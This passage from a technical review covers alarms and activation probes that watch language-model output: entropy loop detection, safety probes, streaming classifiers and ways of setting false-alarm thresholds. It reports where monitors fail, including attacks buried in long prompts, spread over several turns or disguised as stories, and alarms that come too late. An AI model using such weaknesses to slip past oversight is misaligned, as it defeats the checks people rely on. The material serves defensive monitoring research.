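This score can detect a loop but can hardly predict one, because the onset is the first token of the first cycle and the model becomes unusually confident only when it starts to repeat that cycle. Averaging over a window adds further delay. The windows chosen for Apertus and Mistral were 512 tokens long, and the median alarm came about 500 tokens after the onset, when the loop filled most of the window.

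Shorter windows didn't solve this, because sound answers also contain short stretches with almost no entropy. With windows of up to 64 tokens and false alarms capped at 1%, the alarm flagged less than 2% of the tokens in loops. High peaks cause a similar problem, because sound answers also contain harmless forks.

To catch both loops and uncertain mistakes, an operator needs a low-entropy alarm and a high-entropy alarm, which share the false-alarm budget.

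### Is unsafe text uncertain?

A model can write harmful instructions as fluently as harmless ones. Once it has started to comply with a harmful request, its predictions of the text that follows may show little uncertainty.

The closest evidence concerns mean entropy. *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 1,000 jailbreak attempts, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In every model, harmful answers had higher mean entropy than refusals. Harmful answers averaged 1.16 and refusals 0.48 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 1.02 and 0.65 for Qwen2.5-7B, which had the smallest gap. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with the same spread, the reported effect sizes would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.66 to 0.76.

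But refusals are a poor comparison group for an alarm. Safety training makes models repeat a few standard refusals, so their low entropy is unsurprising. The alarm has to separate harmful answers from ordinary helpful ones, but Shen and colleagues didn't include helpful answers. They also found that entropy in harmful answers was higher throughout the text, which favours using mean entropy over peak entropy.

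Even the difference in uncertainty between answers and refusals may not be general. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) compared cases where three vision-language models answered with cases where they refused, and found that entropy and the gap between the two most likely tokens were broadly similar in both groups.

Nobody seems to have tested peak token uncertainty on unsafe turns, either against ordinary answers or at a fixed false-alarm rate. De Negri and colleagues say their protocol would suit harmful content but leave that test to future work. They also suggest fixing the share of missed failures instead of the share of false alarms, since missing a harmful answer can be worse than a false alarm.

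### How safety probes combine token scores

A trained probe can measure harm directly, but its scores still have to be combined into a decision. The best way to combine them depends on how much of the text reveals the harm.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize conversations where a mistake could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. It compared six ways of combining token scores: the mean, the maximum, the last score, the highest 40-token average, and two weighted averages. One weighted average gives more weight to high-scoring tokens, and the other uses learned weights. These two and the plain mean did best overall. The maximum and the highest 40-token average came close on one set of medical conversations, perhaps because specific words revealed the stakes.

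The researchers suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its tokens. Averaging across tokens suits that task. The best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on the development data, but it caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best language-model classifier, which takes far more compute to run, caught 55%.

Kramár and colleagues studied the different problem of detecting a single harmful request inside a very long prompt. They trained their probes for Gemini on short prompts and tested them on prompts full of code, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens in the harmless set. The table shows the linear probe that averages over all tokens and three of their other designs.

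| How the probe combines token scores | False alarms, short coding prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Learned weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Maximum | 1.9% | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Highest ten-token average | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The maximum doesn't miss any attacks, but it flags nearly half of the harmless long prompts. Its threshold came from short prompts, and a long prompt gives it many more chances of a high score. If those chances were independent, the rise from 1.9% to 44% would correspond to about 30 times as many of them. The ten-token average greatly reduces the effect of isolated high scores while still responding to a short harmful request. (The probes also differ in other ways. The one in the third row, for example, computes several scores per token and adds up the highest value of each.)

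The amount of smoothing determines how much a lone spike raises the running average. In the probe with a 13.55% false alarm rate on long prompts, each new token had a weight of one half, so a lone spike raised the average by half its height. In an unweighted ten-token window, it would raise the average by a tenth of its height.

Training directly on long prompts also worked, but it required 22 times the resources. A probe with learned weights trained this way missed 1.3% of long attacks and had a false alarm rate of 1.2%. No design solved the whole problem. The probe with the ten-token average, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. All these tests concern prompts, so they don't show how early a probe would stop an unsafe answer.

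### Probes that run while the model writes

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a probe that monitors both the prompt and the answer, as Claude writes it, for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. During training, they average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens so that a single spike has little effect. In use, they replace this average with an exponential moving average because it requires storing only one number.

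The training labels apply to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. Ordinary training would push the probe to score that harmless opening as partly harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position t by

exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ)

where z̄ₜ is the smoothed score at that position and the sum covers all positions. A position with a score of 3 gets about 150 times the weight of one with a score of −2. Training therefore concentrates on the most suspicious passage, much as a worst-window score does, and it heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

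The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The smoothing and the weighting each reduced that figure, and combining them worked best. However, an attack counted as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point, even after the harmful part, so the result doesn't show how often the probe gave early warning.

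The earlier *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested whether alarms came in time. It cut each blocked answer at the token where the classifier's score first passed its threshold, and had a language model judge the text the user would already have seen. That text was harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all jailbreak attempts. This measures how often the alarm came too late, without anyone having to mark exactly where the harm began.

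*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) presents a monitor that stops an answer once k tokens have harmful scores. This rule depends on the k-th highest score so far, which is the peak when k = 1.

Raising k reduces false alarms much less if false flags cluster. Suppose a sound answer has 0.2 false flags on average.

| Flags needed to stop the answer | False-alarm rate, independent flags | False-alarm rate, clusters of four |
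|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 5% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5% |

In the last column, one cluster is enough to stop the answer, whatever k the operator picks. De Negri and colleagues also note that the tests measured how much of an answer this monitor read before stopping it, but not whether the harm had already begun.

*NExT-Guard* (2026) compares alarms with the onset of unsafe content in 300 answers, using unsafe tokens marked by human annotators. Two existing monitors, including a version of the one that counts harmful tokens, tended to stop answers before the unsafe content appeared. The distribution of NExT-Guard's own alarms was much closer to that of the true onsets. However, the two distributions could look the same even if individual alarms were far from the onsets in their own answers, with half much too early and half much too late.

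The paper treats the early stops as premature and attributes them to keywords, but by PREWARN's standards they could equally be successful warnings. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because all its answers were unsafe. A monitor that reacts to keywords will stop many safe answers on similar topics, whereas one that has learned to anticipate harm should rarely do so.

*ForeSight* (2026) uses the model's hidden states after just one token to predict whether the finished answer will be harmful. Each answer gets only one score, so the peak score doesn't grow with length. But the prediction can't change if the answer later becomes harmful. The method suits harm that is effectively determined from the start, like committed failure in reasoning.

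### Setting the threshold by counting

An operator can usually set an alarm's threshold without fitting a tail distribution, by collecting the peak scores of sound answers and choosing a level that only a small share of them exceed. De Negri and colleagues set their thresholds in essentially this way.

Conformal prediction is a version of this method with a guarantee. For a false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the calibration peak with rank

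⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the lowest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 1,000 sound answers and α = 1%, that is the 991st peak, or the tenth highest. If the next sound answer comes from the same source, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten, so the false-alarm probability is 10/1,001, just under 1%. The scores can have any distribution, and the tokens within an answer can be dependent, because each answer counts once.

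The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. The true false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets, following a beta distribution. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) gives the formula. For 1,000 calibration answers with no ties, this formula implies the following.

| Target rate | Threshold | Range of true rates for 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
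| 5% | 50th highest peak | 3.7–6.4% |
| 1% | 10th highest peak | 0.5–1.7% |
| 0.1% | highest peak | 0.003–0.37% |
| 0.01% | infinite | no alarm ever goes off |

Counting works for false-alarm rates down to about 1/n, but it is very imprecise near that limit. For rates below 1/(n + 1), only an infinite threshold is guaranteed to meet the target.

The guarantee also covers only the overall mix of answers, not each type of request, and it no longer holds if that mix changes.

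### Extending the threshold with a fitted tail

For lower false-alarm rates, Pasche and colleagues combine conformal prediction with a generalized Pareto distribution. They fit the distribution to the highest 5% of calibration scores and extrapolate to the target rate.

In their simulations with heavy-tailed data, the plain extrapolated threshold was often too low when the calibration set was small. They therefore recommend a more cautious threshold:

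1. Split the target rate α into two roughly equal parts, α₁ and α₂.
2. Use the fitted tail to estimate the level that a share α₁ of scores exceed.
3. Calculate a confidence interval for that level that is wrong with probability α₂.
4. Set the threshold at the upper end of the interval.

If the confidence interval is accurate, a new score exceeds the threshold with probability at most α. But the interval depends on the fitted tail, so this guarantee is weaker than the one from counting. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes this guarantee as holding only for large samples and under certain assumptions.

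The extra caution can make an alarm nearly useless. Suppose 1,000 sound answers provide 50 peaks above the 95th percentile, and the excesses have a fitted scale of 0.3 nats and a tail index of 0. For a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, the plain estimate puts the threshold 1.9 nats above the 95th percentile. The cautious method, with a standard approximation for the interval, puts it about 5.2 nats above, a level few failures are likely to reach. The two thresholds differ mostly because 50 peaks are too few to estimate a one-in-10,000 event precisely.

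Pasche and colleagues tested calibration sets of 1,000 to 10,000 scores and target rates from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. The version with the most reliable intervals nearly always met the target. In the hardest case, with 1,000 scores and a target of one in 100,000, that version's calculation had numerical difficulties in up to 85% of runs. The researchers suggest using a bootstrap interval instead.

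They also forecast the daily flow of the river Aare in Bern, using ten years of data for calibration and 38 for testing. The cautious thresholds met every target, but at the strictest one, only 1.4 exceedances were expected in the whole test period. They gave more weight to calibration days from the same time of year as the forecast, because floods are seasonal. An operator could likewise give more weight to sound coding answers when setting the threshold for a coding request.

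There seems to be no published test of this method on token scores. For a busy service, it may be simpler to collect more sound answers, since 100,000 of them are enough to estimate a one-in-1,000 level fairly precisely by counting. The fitted tail is more useful for a new model, or for a rare type of request with few sound examples.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one answer in 10,000 is a failure, and an alarm catches 80% of failures and flags 1% of sound answers. A million answers contain 100 failures, and the alarm catches 80 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 sound answers. Only 80 of the 10,079 alarms, about 0.8%, are correct.

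| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million answers | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 80 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 80 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 80 | 44% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 80 | 89% |

For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 12,500. An operator with only a few thousand sound answers would need to extrapolate to a rate that low, and would need far more answers to confirm it with a breach-rate backtest.

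The table is optimistic because it holds the share of failures caught at 80% as the threshold rises. In tests by De Negri and colleagues, lowering the false-alarm budget for Llama from 5% to 1% cut the share of loops that set off the entropy alarm from 84% to 19%. The AUROC of 0.966 did not indicate such a steep drop.

A second check can help more than a stricter threshold. Suppose a slower classifier examines all 10,079 flagged answers, clears 99% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the real failures. That leaves 72 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so 42% are correct. The gain is smaller if both checks make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe is well suited to use alongside a classifier.

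The production system uses a probe to decide which exchanges to send to a second classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, where the system recorded its decisions without acting on them, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% overall. At that rate, if one exchange in 10,000 were dangerous, at most a fifth of the flagged exchanges would be dangerous. In a separate test, attackers made about 198,000 attempts to get past the system and found one serious weakness.
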